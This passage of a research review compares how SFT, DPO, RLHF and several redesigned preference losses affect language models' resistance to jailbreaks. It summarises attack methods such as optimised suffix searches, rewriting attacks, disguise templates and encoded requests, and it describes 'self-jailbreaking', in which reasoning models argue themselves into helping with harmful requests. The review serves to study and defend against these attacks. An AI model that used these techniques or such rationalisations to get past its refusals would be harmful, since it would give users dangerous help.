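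For comparison, the team collected or trained models that had learned to refuse through SFT alone. One was a Llama 2 7B base model they trained to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. Another was trained on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples. On plain harmful requests, several of these models were almost as safe as the preference-trained ones, but a direct suffix search quickly overcame their refusals. After 100 steps, success rates had risen by 40 points or more on the imitation-trained models and not at all on Llama 2 7B Chat and one Starling model. Suffixes that worked on an imitation-trained model also tended to work on harmful requests outside the 25 used in the search.

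So a model can copy refusals from example answers without becoming as resistant to jailbreaks as the model that wrote them. It is much less clear whether preference training produced that resistance, because several of the six models had also undergone extensive red-teaming, in which human testers look for attacks that work so that developers can improve the model. The imitation-trained models had not undergone comparable testing.

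The models' system prompts also differed. Llama 2 and Starling ran with a prompt that forbids harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco ran with a neutral one. OpenChat, which had no preference training for safety, used the same protective prompt and also resisted transferred suffixes. But the prompt can't fully explain the resistance, because the Gemma models resisted transfer without any system prompt, and the team had trained some of the easily broken models with Llama 2's protective prompt.

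The study includes only one pair of models with the same base model and dataset. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public set of human preference data, once with SFT and once with DPO. Jailbreaks succeeded against the DPO version as quickly as against the SFT version, and the final success rates were similar. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. That is plausible, because *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* also reports that DPO failed to teach refusals at about that size. Even so, the study has no matched pair in which preference training helped, and the large differences it found are between models whose whole development differed.

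### Measuring the attacker's compute

A success rate after ten attempts treats all attempts alike, although a single step of a suffix search can require more than a hundred passes through the model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the floating-point operations instead. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, the cost is about

2 · N · L FLOPs

An 8-billion-parameter model that writes a 250-token answer therefore uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. The compute total for an attack includes the target's answers, any gradient computations, any second model that writes prompts, and the judge that checks each answer. Counting stops when the attack succeeds or reaches ten steps.

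The main measure is the compute an attack needs to reach 50% success. This is the average compute spent per request up to the first step by which the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the required compute counts as infinite, although the attack might have reached 50% with more steps.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with ten random seeds each:

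- The template attack needs only chat access. It puts the request into a stock disguise, chosen at random at each step.
- The rewriting attack, known as PAIR, also needs only chat access. A second language model rewords the request after each failure.
- The suffix search is GCG again, so it needs the weights. It had at most ten steps here, and it looked for a separate suffix for each request.

All three attacks took little compute. One run over the 200 requests took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour for the template and rewriting attacks and 3 to 10 GPU-hours for the suffix search, or between 9 seconds and 3 minutes of GPU time per request. Training that doubles the compute an attack needs will deter few attackers.

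The absolute compute totals may be unreliable. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens at each step, so by the formula it should use about 32 TFLOPs per step, but the lowest reported total for reaching 50% success is 8.2 TFLOPs. Comparisons between models under the same attack are more reliable, since any accounting error should affect the models similarly.

### Tulu 3 after each training stage

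The developers of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, released a checkpoint from each training stage, so the stages can be compared. The table gives the success rates that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured on HarmBench within ten steps.

| Tulu 3 8B checkpoint | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Suffix search | Compute to 50%, template attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 TFLOPs |
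| After SFT | 50% | 42% | 31% | 52.4 TFLOPs |
| After DPO | 67% | 75% | 52% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| After RLVR | 90% | 79% | 54% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

The SFT model was the hardest to break under all three attacks, and DPO raised the success rate of each. RLVR then raised it slightly for the rewriting attack and the suffix search, and a lot for the template attack. Assuming the template attack's ten attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had about a 7% chance of success after SFT, 10% after DPO and 21% after RLVR. These figures are rough because real attempts differ in strength.

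SFT and DPO ranked in the same order under all three attacks on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, though it shares some requests with HarmBench. Latif and colleagues also found a similar decline after DPO in Olmo 3, mostly in tests without jailbreaks.

The rewriting attack's figures are the least reliable because the judge receives the reworded request instead of the original. In one example from the paper, a request about pirating files without getting caught had become a question about sharing open-source software by the tenth rewording, and the judge counted the answer as a successful attack. Some of the successes behind the 75% and 79% figures may therefore be harmless answers to harmless questions. The other two attacks have this problem much less because they leave the harmful request in place, and SFT and DPO rank in the same order under them.

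Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the decline after DPO to overfitting on a fixed set of preference pairs that contains few attacks, but they didn't test this. The cause may be broader, because the RLVR stage uses no preference pairs yet reduced resistance to the template attack the most. Further training of any kind may erode refusals if it mostly rewards other behavior.

### Reinforcement learning aimed at safety

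Alibaba's Qwen3-4B comes in an ordinary version and a version called SafeRL, which had additional reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training used adversarial prompts in natural language. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same three attacks on both.

Safety training cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% and raised the compute needed for 50% success from 31 to 45 TFLOPs. It had little effect on the template attack, whose success rate fell from 86% to 83% while the compute needed rose from 21 to 25 TFLOPs. On JailbreakBench, the template attack's success rate was one percentage point higher after safety training, though the compute needed again rose. Safety training made the model much more vulnerable to the suffix search, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

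The paper attributes this result to the training data, which covered natural-language attacks but nothing like the strings a suffix search finds. That would explain why safety training didn't help against suffixes, but not why it nearly doubled their success rate, and nobody has shown what caused the increase.

Protection also varied by subject. The template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success against SafeRL on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack gained more success per unit of compute against SafeRL than against the ordinary version. An average over all subjects can therefore look better after safety training even though the model has become easier to exploit for some kinds of crime.

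### IBM's comparison of SFT, DPO and RLHF

In a 2025 study at IBM Research, *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues tested seven open models on the 520 requests in the AdvBench dataset. Three were trained with SFT, two with DPO and two with RLHF. The two Zephyr 7B models are especially useful to compare because the DPO version is the SFT version after further training.

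The team varied both the attack and the wording around each request. Some prompts included a fixed line about the answer's format. A protective system prompt was present throughout. The table gives the attack success rates on the Zephyr pair. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a success.

| Attack | SFT, with the line | DPO, with the line | SFT, without the line | DPO, without the line |
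|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | 96% | 12% | 0% | under 1% |
| Optimised suffix | 95% | 19% | 54% | 33% |
| Emotional pressure | 85% | 9% | 49% | 23% |
| Up to 100 varied attempts | 73% | 34% | 36% | 51% |

When the prompt included the line, the DPO model was far more resistant to every attack. Without the line, its advantage disappeared for encoded requests and shrank for suffixes and emotional pressure, and the DPO model was less resistant than the other model to repeated attempts. Someone who tested only one version of the prompt could have concluded that DPO cuts attack success by 84 points, or that it makes no difference.

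Most of the encoding attack's effect came from the line itself. With the line and no encoding, the SFT model gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests and the DPO model to 20%. The line influences how an answer begins, which should have a large effect if alignment is shallow. In this pair of models, DPO evidently protected against the line much better than SFT alone.

The exact figures are uncertain. For repeated attempts in the same configuration, one appendix table gives 73% for SFT and 34% for DPO, while another gives 100% and 85%. DPO does better in both, by 39 percentage points in the first and 15 in the second. The optimised suffixes also differed in length between the two models.

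Machado and colleagues found the two RLHF models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, less sensitive to changes in the prompt than the other models. They do not credit RLHF in general. Both models come from Meta, so another part of Meta's safety work could be responsible.

### How harmless training can undo refusals

Many developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied how this training affects refusals when the data contain only mathematics, science, puzzles or code. They tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak.

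The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. The rate rose whether the developers had used SFT, reinforcement learning or both. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. The threshold for harm was low, since any score of 2 or more on a scale from 1 to 5 appears to have counted, but the same scale applied before and after the training.

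The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In many cases, however, the models' own reasoning produced a justification for helping, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. For example, a model might write that a request for help with stealing card details is illegal, then add that the user could be a security professional testing defences. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, so the rest must have other causes.

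They tested whether these rationalisations influence s1.1-7B by regenerating each sentence containing one until the rationalisation was gone, while keeping all the earlier reasoning. The original sentences shifted the model's internal state towards compliance and away from a representation of harm, while the replacements had almost no effect on either. This is good evidence that the rationalisations influence the model's decision and don't just justify one it has already made.

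Written reasoning can make a model less safe without any change to its weights. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models and found that turning it on raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 9 percentage points at four model sizes. The much larger increases in Yong and Bach's experiments are probably due in large part to the training itself, though the two studies used different models and requests.

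Yong and Bach repaired the damage by retraining s1.1-7B from its starting model with 50 safety examples added to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe answers still contained a self-jailbreaking passage, but the model refused anyway.

The main result of this repair concerns plain requests, which fifty examples can evidently teach a model to refuse again. It doesn't establish whether they also restore resistance to a determined attacker. The imitation-trained models of Meade and colleagues also refused plain requests well, one of them after 2,000 safety examples, but a suffix search still broke them. Meade and colleagues warn against claims of safety based on small amounts of fine-tuning.

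### Explaining the disagreement

Differences between base models can't explain the main conflict in these results. Llama 2 7B Chat shares a base model with several of the imitation-trained models that were easily jailbroken. The two Zephyr models also share a base model, as do all the Tulu 3 checkpoints. Resistance increased after DPO within the Zephyr pair and decreased within the Tulu 3 series.

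The two model lines differed in how safe they were before DPO. Zephyr's SFT stage used a general dialogue dataset, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests when the prompt contained the added line and no other attack, which left a lot of room for improvement. Tulu 3's SFT stage already included dedicated safety data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), who reuse the Tulu 3 recipe in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, note that these data include jailbreaks collected from real users. The Tulu 3 SFT model had therefore been trained on attacks, and later stages with other goals could easily undo some of that training. So the Zephyr experiment compared a model with little safety training to its improved successor, while the Tulu 3 experiment compared a safety-trained model to a successor trained further for general use.

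Other evidence shows that data can matter a great deal even when the training method stays the same. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used SFT throughout. They searched Tulu 3's SFT data for examples that push a model's weights in the same direction as unsafe answers do, and removed the top 20%. Models trained on the remainder had GCG success rates up to 22% lower, and mostly kept or improved their abilities. The removed examples looked harmless and included arithmetic word problems, direct coding tasks and records of failed tool use.

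Safety also varies widely after reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Unsafe rates on one benchmark ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. The base model's rate was 39.0%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that imitation training on one set of safety examples with written reasoning made reasoning models safer, while training on two other sets had little effect or made them worse.

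There is still some evidence that the training method matters by itself. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues also attacked their models trained with SFT, SFT on written reasoning and ORPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, two attacks that reframe the request succeeded 57% and 65% of the time after ordinary SFT. After ORPO, nearly all attacks failed. But after SFT on written reasoning, the reframing attacks succeeded only between 10% and 17% of the time, so better example answers achieved most of ORPO's improvement without any rejected answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested each type of attack on only 60 requests, and they call the results preliminary.

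Preference training may therefore help when the pairs are about safety, even though it does harm when they are general. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives further evidence that safety pairs help. It compared DPO with methods that steer a model's internal activations, and DPO had the lowest attack success rates under two template attacks on three base models. But DPO also lost the most resistance when the models were fine-tuned further on harmless data, with attack success rising by 27 points on average. Refusals learned through DPO can apparently weaken in a later training stage, as Tulu 3's refusals from SFT did.

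Another part of the disagreement comes from differences between the attacks. Both Meade and colleagues and Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG, but the first group searched for up to a day for a single suffix that works on 25 requests, while the second searched for a separate suffix for each request and stopped after ten steps. A model that is hard to break with a universal suffix can still be easy to break one request at a time. The two studies' results on transfer roughly agree. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues found on a half-billion-parameter model worked on the larger Qwen3-8B for 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests.

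A difference between models can also seem more or less important depending on the attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, a suffix search needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The template attack needed 2.8 times as much, and it still succeeded 94% of the time on the largest model. An attacker will choose the attack that needs less compute, so the gain against suffixes is of little practical use unless the model also resists templates.

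The choice of judge can change which model appears more resistant to jailbreaks. In the IBM study, encoded requests succeeded 8% of the time on the imitation-trained Vicuna and 23% of the time on the RLHF-trained Llama 2, according to the main judge. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rates were 16% and 11%. After auditing their own judge, Chang and colleagues corrected the average rate of non-refusal on jailbreak prompts from 53% to 28%. Such errors distort a comparison of training methods if they are larger for one method's style of answer than for another's.

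### The luck of a single training run

Most of these studies test one model per method, so some of the differences could be chance. To measure how much, Chang and colleagues pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 data recipes. They then put each model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with the training examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models, and each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

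Almost the same prompts jailbroke two models from the same pretraining run, with a correlation of 0.98 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.78 when the data also differed. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs trained on the same examples in a different order, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs.

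Average vulnerability was more stable. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, about as much as recipes differed from each other. Comparing two recipes using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time. With three pretraining runs, the typical error fell to 2.0 points.

These figures come from small models and a fixed set of prompts, so they are only a rough guide to the studies above. The 17- to 33-point drop in resistance after DPO in Tulu 3 looks far too large to be chance, especially since all the checkpoints come from one pretraining run. The 3-point change in the template attack on SafeRL could easily be chance. A ranking of attacks on one model is even less reliable, because a model from another pretraining run may have different weak spots.

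### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of the training method would start with two copies of the same SFT model. One would be trained with DPO on safety pairs, and the other with more SFT on the chosen answers from those pairs, with the same amount of other data mixed in. Without the second copy, any benefit of DPO could come from training on more refusals, and any harm could come from training for longer. Meade and colleagues came closest to this design, but they trained only one pair of very small models.

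Each method would also need its own tuning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It found that the trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals under SFT depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of example answers or the amount of compute. The study used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for both SFT and DPO, which is 300 times the rate in the Bilibili recipe for DPO. That isn't necessarily wrong, because the best rate depends on the model and on how many of its weights the training changes, but a shared setting can favour one method by accident.

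Researchers should then run the attacks from scratch on each model, with the same system prompt, access and limit on attempts and compute. Reusing suffixes found on the SFT model would favour the DPO model, because the DPO model would face only transferred attacks while the SFT model faced direct ones. The tests should include low-compute attacks through the chat window as well as searches with full access to the weights, since SafeRL improved against one kind and got worse against the other. The judge should receive the original harmful request, and people should label a sample of answers from every model.

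Tests of jailbreak resistance also need to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, on the same models. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compares a DPO-trained model with an SFT-trained one that checks its draft answer for safety. The SFT model resisted jailbreaks better on average. The DPO model did better on plain harmful requests and against one of the attacks, but it also rejected many harmless requests. The two models were trained on different data, so this result is weak evidence about DPO itself. However, the comparisons by Meade, Ehghaghi, Machado and their colleagues don't include over-refusal rates that would rule out a similar effect.

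Finally, the whole experiment should be repeated on models from several pretraining runs. Three runs would be enough to detect a difference of about ten points, if the variation Chang and colleagues found in small models holds for larger ones. This would be expensive at the sizes people use, since few developers release more than one run. A cheaper compromise is to repeat the matched comparison on existing base models from several families and check whether the difference keeps the same sign.

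## Experiments with preference losses redesigned to resist jailbreaks

If ordinary DPO teaches refusals badly, a developer can change the preference pairs, the loss, or both. Several groups tried this between February 2025 and September 2026, and nearly all reported fewer successful attacks or fewer needless refusals.

The value of such a result depends largely on the test. An adaptive attack, designed or tuned against the trained model, is a much more demanding test than a fixed list of prompts. Reports of a low attack success rate also need to include the over-refusal rate. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to the same training.

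### Plain DPO on disguised requests

A new loss is worth using only if it beats plain DPO with good data. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, examined how much the data alone can achieve. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them in about 20 jailbreak styles, which produced a dataset of 61,830 prompts called Egida. They ran the training prompts on each model they wanted to protect and used its harmful answers as the rejected ones. The chosen answers came from two unrelated models. This gave each protected model between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

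The test prompts covered topics and jailbreak styles that were absent from training. Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), at a computing cost of a few dollars per model. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 training pairs, except on the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. The model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The number of pairs also mattered more than the variety of topics or styles in them.

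This is good evidence that DPO on attack-style prompts carries over to other prompts of the same general kind. However, the test attacks were fixed templates that nobody reworked after a model refused them, and one belongs to the same attack family as two of the training styles. In the paper's summary, the most successful unseen style succeeds about 5% of the time. This figure is rough because the judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters on only 78% of the answers the raters felt able to classify. The raters agreed with one another about as often.

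Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. Three of the four models refused about as many of these as before training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, also the safest model, refused more than 20% after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. Its learning rate was ten times that of the small models, but the large Qwen model had the same rate without this problem. After training on 50,000 pairs from a wider collection, the small Llama model refused up to 35% of the general OR-Bench prompts and 70% of a harder subset.

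Every chosen answer in the Egida pairs was a refusal, so the data had no examples of when to help. The paper still advises against adding harmless requests to the training set. *How I Aligned Your Model* includes them to keep a model from refusing too much, and the Llama results suggest that including them is safer, at least for large sets of pairs.

### Training the refusal directly

Zhao and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their gradient analysis had suggested that DPO stops reinforcing a refusal too early, so they replaced the comparison between answers with two separate objectives:

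L = −log π(refusal | request + first k tokens of the harmful answer) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π(harmful)/π_ref(harmful) ) )

The left-hand term is SFT on a refusal that follows a harmful opening of random length k, which teaches the model to recover after starting badly. The right-hand term is negative preference optimisation, which makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. Its effect weakens as that answer becomes less likely, while the SFT term continues to reinforce the refusal.

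A weighted version gives more importance to the words that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". It multiplies the SFT loss on each token by

( π_DPO(token) / π_ref(token) )^(1/τ)

where π_DPO is a model already trained with DPO and τ = 5. A token that DPO made 32 times as likely therefore counts double.

The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. The table gives the success rates of attacks on the Llama model and, in the last column, the model's refusal rate on the XSTest benchmark.

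| Training | Forced opening | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Readable optimised prompt (AutoDAN) | Multi-turn conversation | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Dual-objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
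| Dual-objective, weighted | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the protection against forced openings came from SFT on refusals that follow a harmful opening, without any rejected answers. Adding the second objective cut the success of the two optimised attacks by a further 4 to 5 points, which is useful but much smaller than the gain suggested by the comparison with the original model.

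Zhao and colleagues optimised the suffixes and prompts against the original model and reused them on every trained version, so the attacks were not adaptive. They also reused the conversations, including the original model's replies. Even so, these conversations worked nearly as well after training as before. The Llama test used 94 conversations, so the best result in the table amounts to 42 successes instead of 49.

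The team also tested a publicly released version of the same Llama model trained with representation rerouting, a method that changes a model's internal activations to make it resist attacks. This version did better than the weighted dual-objective model on both optimised attacks (4.5% and 0%) and on conversations (21.3%), but worse on forced openings (33.8%). Its training data resembled the benchmark used for the optimised attacks, which may have helped it on those attacks, but the conversations came from a different benchmark.

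The XSTest column is hard to interpret. The paper describes the test set as 350 safe queries, but XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, plus 200 harmful ones for contrast, as Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) explain in *Suan*. If the count of 350 is right, at least 100 of the prompts were ones a model should refuse. That would explain why the original model refused 41%, and the rise to 44% could then reflect more refusals of harmful prompts, more refusals of harmless ones, or both.

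### Changing how hard the loss pushes

DPO multiplies each update by a weight that shrinks as the margin m grows. SafeDPO, which Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues published in 2025, delays that. It requires a label for whether each answer is safe. If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, training swaps them, and it drops any pair in which both are unsafe. For a pair with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, the loss becomes

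L = −log σ( m − Δ )

where Δ is a positive constant. At a margin of 5, where DPO's weight is down to 0.007, setting Δ = 5 would keep it at 0.5. So SafeDPO pushes the two answers much further apart, but like DPO it never specifies how likely the refusal itself should be.

Cherednichenko and Klypa went the other way. Their method, Suan, reduces the push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and penalises any large change in the probability of either answer:

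L = −log σ( log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ · log(π/π_ref) )

The sum runs over the chosen and the rejected answer. With τ = 1, the setting used in the paper, the weight is only 0.27 when the two answers are equally likely, and it falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The penalty also differs between cases that have the same DPO loss. At β = 0.1, it is about 2.4 for log-ratios of +25 and −25, but 3.4 for −10 and −60, where both answers have become less likely.

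They compared the methods on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on general instructions and then one epoch on a public safety dataset of about 27,000 examples. The comparison also included IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever larger one. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (hard) | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval (1–5) |
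|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO had a lower attack success rate than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests, far more than Suan did. Suan's balance looks better for most assistants, though a developer worried mainly about rare, very dangerous requests might still prefer DPO.

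None of these tests involved jailbreaks, which the paper leaves to future work. "Attack success" here means that a model complied with a plainly worded harmful request. Suan's lighter push could make refusals easier to break, or its limits on drift could protect them.

SafeDPO's low helpfulness score also makes its safety score hard to trust, since a model that writes nonsense produces few harmful answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa discount the safety scores of models whose general quality collapsed. Their setup, which combined heavily compressed models with small trainable add-ons and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, may have caused part of the collapse. Such add-ons usually need a higher rate than full training, but SafeDPO did not collapse in another study that used rates of 3 to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

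### Balancing the two sides of a pair

That other study was by a different team with a similar name: Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They suspected that DPO overfits to whichever answer in a pair the model already understands better. As a measure of understanding they used an estimate of mutual information, written I, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Balanced DPO then multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by

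λ_chosen = 2 · I_rejected^α / (I_chosen^α + I_rejected^α)

λ_rejected = 2 · I_chosen^α / (I_chosen^α + I_rejected^α)

with α = 1.5. If the chosen answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight is 0.52 and the other's is 1.48. A separate scaling factor keeps the overall strength of each update close to that of DPO.

On harmful requests, the refusals tended to have higher mutual information than the harmful answers. Balanced DPO will therefore often weaken the push towards the refusal and strengthen the push away from the harmful answer. Dual-objective training is based on nearly the opposite diagnosis, that DPO does too little to reinforce refusals. Both methods beat DPO in their own tests, so at least one of the explanations is probably incomplete.

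The direct evidence for the overfitting theory is modest. The team split the preference pairs in half by their difference in mutual information and ran ordinary DPO on each half. Mistral 7B gave more safe answers when trained on the half with small differences, by 1.3 points on one benchmark and 4 points on another.

The main experiment compared the losses on three 7-billion-parameter models, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks or harmful requests that each model resisted.

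| Model and training | Plain requests (StrongREJECT) | Reused suffix (GCG) | Rewriting attack (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, original | 80.5% | 97.4% | 58% |
| Qwen2, DPO | 84.0% | 93.5% | 76% |
| Qwen2, SafeDPO | 86.5% | 90.9% | 68% |
| Qwen2, Balanced DPO | 92.0% | 98.6% | 80% |
| Mistral, original | 47.1% | 77.0% | 32% |
| Mistral, DPO | 70.3% | 65.3% | 72% |
| Mistral, SafeDPO | 72.2% | 46.7% | 78% |
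| Mistral, Balanced DPO | 73.5% | 81.8% | 80% |

DPO and SafeDPO protected these two models against rewritten requests but made them more vulnerable to suffixes. Balanced DPO did not make them more vulnerable to suffixes. On the third model, Vicuna, DPO and Balanced DPO performed about equally against suffixes, at 90.5% and 90.9%. Alibaba's SafeRL training had the same mixed effect on Qwen3 as DPO and SafeDPO had on the first two models.

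The rewriting attack was partly adaptive, since an attacking model revised its prompt up to 20 times in response to each target's answers. But it covered only 50 requests, so each request changes the result by 2 percentage points. Balanced DPO outperformed ordinary DPO by two requests on Qwen2, four on Mistral and one on Vicuna.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They used XSTest, a benchmark designed to measure it, but ran only its harmful prompts. Scores on mathematics and other general tasks barely changed, which shows that the models kept their abilities but not whether they refused more harmless requests.

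### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can fail in the reasoning, the final answer or both. Hu and colleagues used SFT to teach base models to reason about safety, training them on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, with explanations written by GPT-4o. In about 15% of the remaining failures, sound reasoning led to a harmful answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one.

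Ordinary DPO treats the whole output as one text. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a DPO loss for each part and adds them up:

L = w_reasoning · L_DPO(reasoning) + w_answer · L_DPO(answer)

A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and of the answer, each between 0 and 1. The weight of each part depends on how much its score differs between the chosen and rejected outputs. If the rejected reasoning scores 0.2 points higher than the chosen reasoning, and the rejected answer scores 0.6 points higher than the chosen answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The pairs come from the model's own responses to disguised harmful requests, five per request.

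The team tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the SORRY-Bench requests and 20 rewordings of them. Average attack success was 5.4% to 7.6% after the reasoning SFT, and the weighted preference training lowered it to 0.6% to 3.4%. The paper's main DPO baseline started from a different SFT model and used different pairs, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A matched comparison on Llama 3.1 8B does isolate that effect. With the same pairs, attack success was 1.83% for DPO and 0.81% for the weighted version.

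Requests in ciphers and other encodings account for about four-fifths of that gap. On all other requests, the two methods differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. Tuning can have a larger effect than that difference. On Llama 3.2 3B, halving the weighted method's learning rate raised attack success from 0.58% to 1.85%. Increasing the learning rate fivefold raised attack success to 6.9% and cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 48.5% to 26.1%, close to guessing.

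The paper also argues that DPO damages general ability, citing a fall in MMLU accuracy from 48.32% to 41.45% on Mistral. It reports the same 41.45%, with an identical spread, for DPO on Llama 2, so one entry may be a copying error. In the matched comparison, DPO scored 57.7% and the weighted version 58.3%.

Many of the 20 rewordings are weak attacks. Before any training, the Llama 3.1 base model gave harmful answers to 70% of the plain requests but only 14% of those reworded with persuasion techniques and 0.3% of the encoded ones. Averaging over all the rewordings makes most of the models look safer than they are on plain requests.

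Hu and colleagues ran a few more attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model. The success rate of a stronger persuasion attack fell from 25% to 1.25%, while that of a template attack stayed at 5%. They report that the harm score under an "adaptive" attack fell from 5.17 to 1.75, but they don't explain how the attack adapted, so this result is weak evidence. When they tried to make the model skip its reasoning, the attack success rate rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%.

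The experiments did not measure over-refusal. It is a real possibility because the preference pairs came only from harmful prompts, even though the source dataset also has harmless prompts that resemble them. Another method, STAIR, did better than the weighted method when both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After three rounds of training, STAIR had an average attack success rate of 1.3% and an MMLU score of 71.3%, compared with 2.9% and 65.3% for the weighted method after one round.

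### Training against disguises, and an attacker that learns

The table compares how hard these experiments tested each method.

| Method | Largest model | Attack adapted to the trained model? | Over-refusal measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on Egida | 72 billion | No, fixed templates | Yes |
| Dual-objective | 8 billion | No, reused attacks and fixed openings | Unclear, probably mixed with harmful prompts |
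| Alignment-Weighted DPO | 8 billion | One small test, method not described | No |
| Balanced DPO | 7 billion | Partly, in the rewriting attack | No |
| Suan, with SafeDPO as a baseline | 12 billion | No jailbreaks | Yes |

The lack of adaptive attacks is the most serious gap, because published defences against prompt injection that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) does test a related method against an attacker trained specifically to defeat it, though the method doesn't use preference pairs. Models often refuse a plain harmful request but comply when it is disguised, for instance as a scene in a film. The method trains the model to answer the disguised request as it would answer the plain one.

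Training uses two copies of the same model. The student sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words. For each token, training reduces

log π_student(token | disguised request) − log π_teacher(token | plain request)

averaged over the student's own answers. If the student opens with "Sure" half the time and the teacher would do so once in a thousand, the difference for that word is about 6.2, and training makes the word less likely.

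The developer needs pairs of prompts, but no chosen or rejected answers. The method also avoids a weakness of DPO, whose loss ignores which other answers gain the probability that the training answers lose. It penalizes the student for any harmful text it starts to produce that the teacher would be unlikely to write. The teacher limits the method, however, because a model that complies with the plain request gives the student no refusal to copy.

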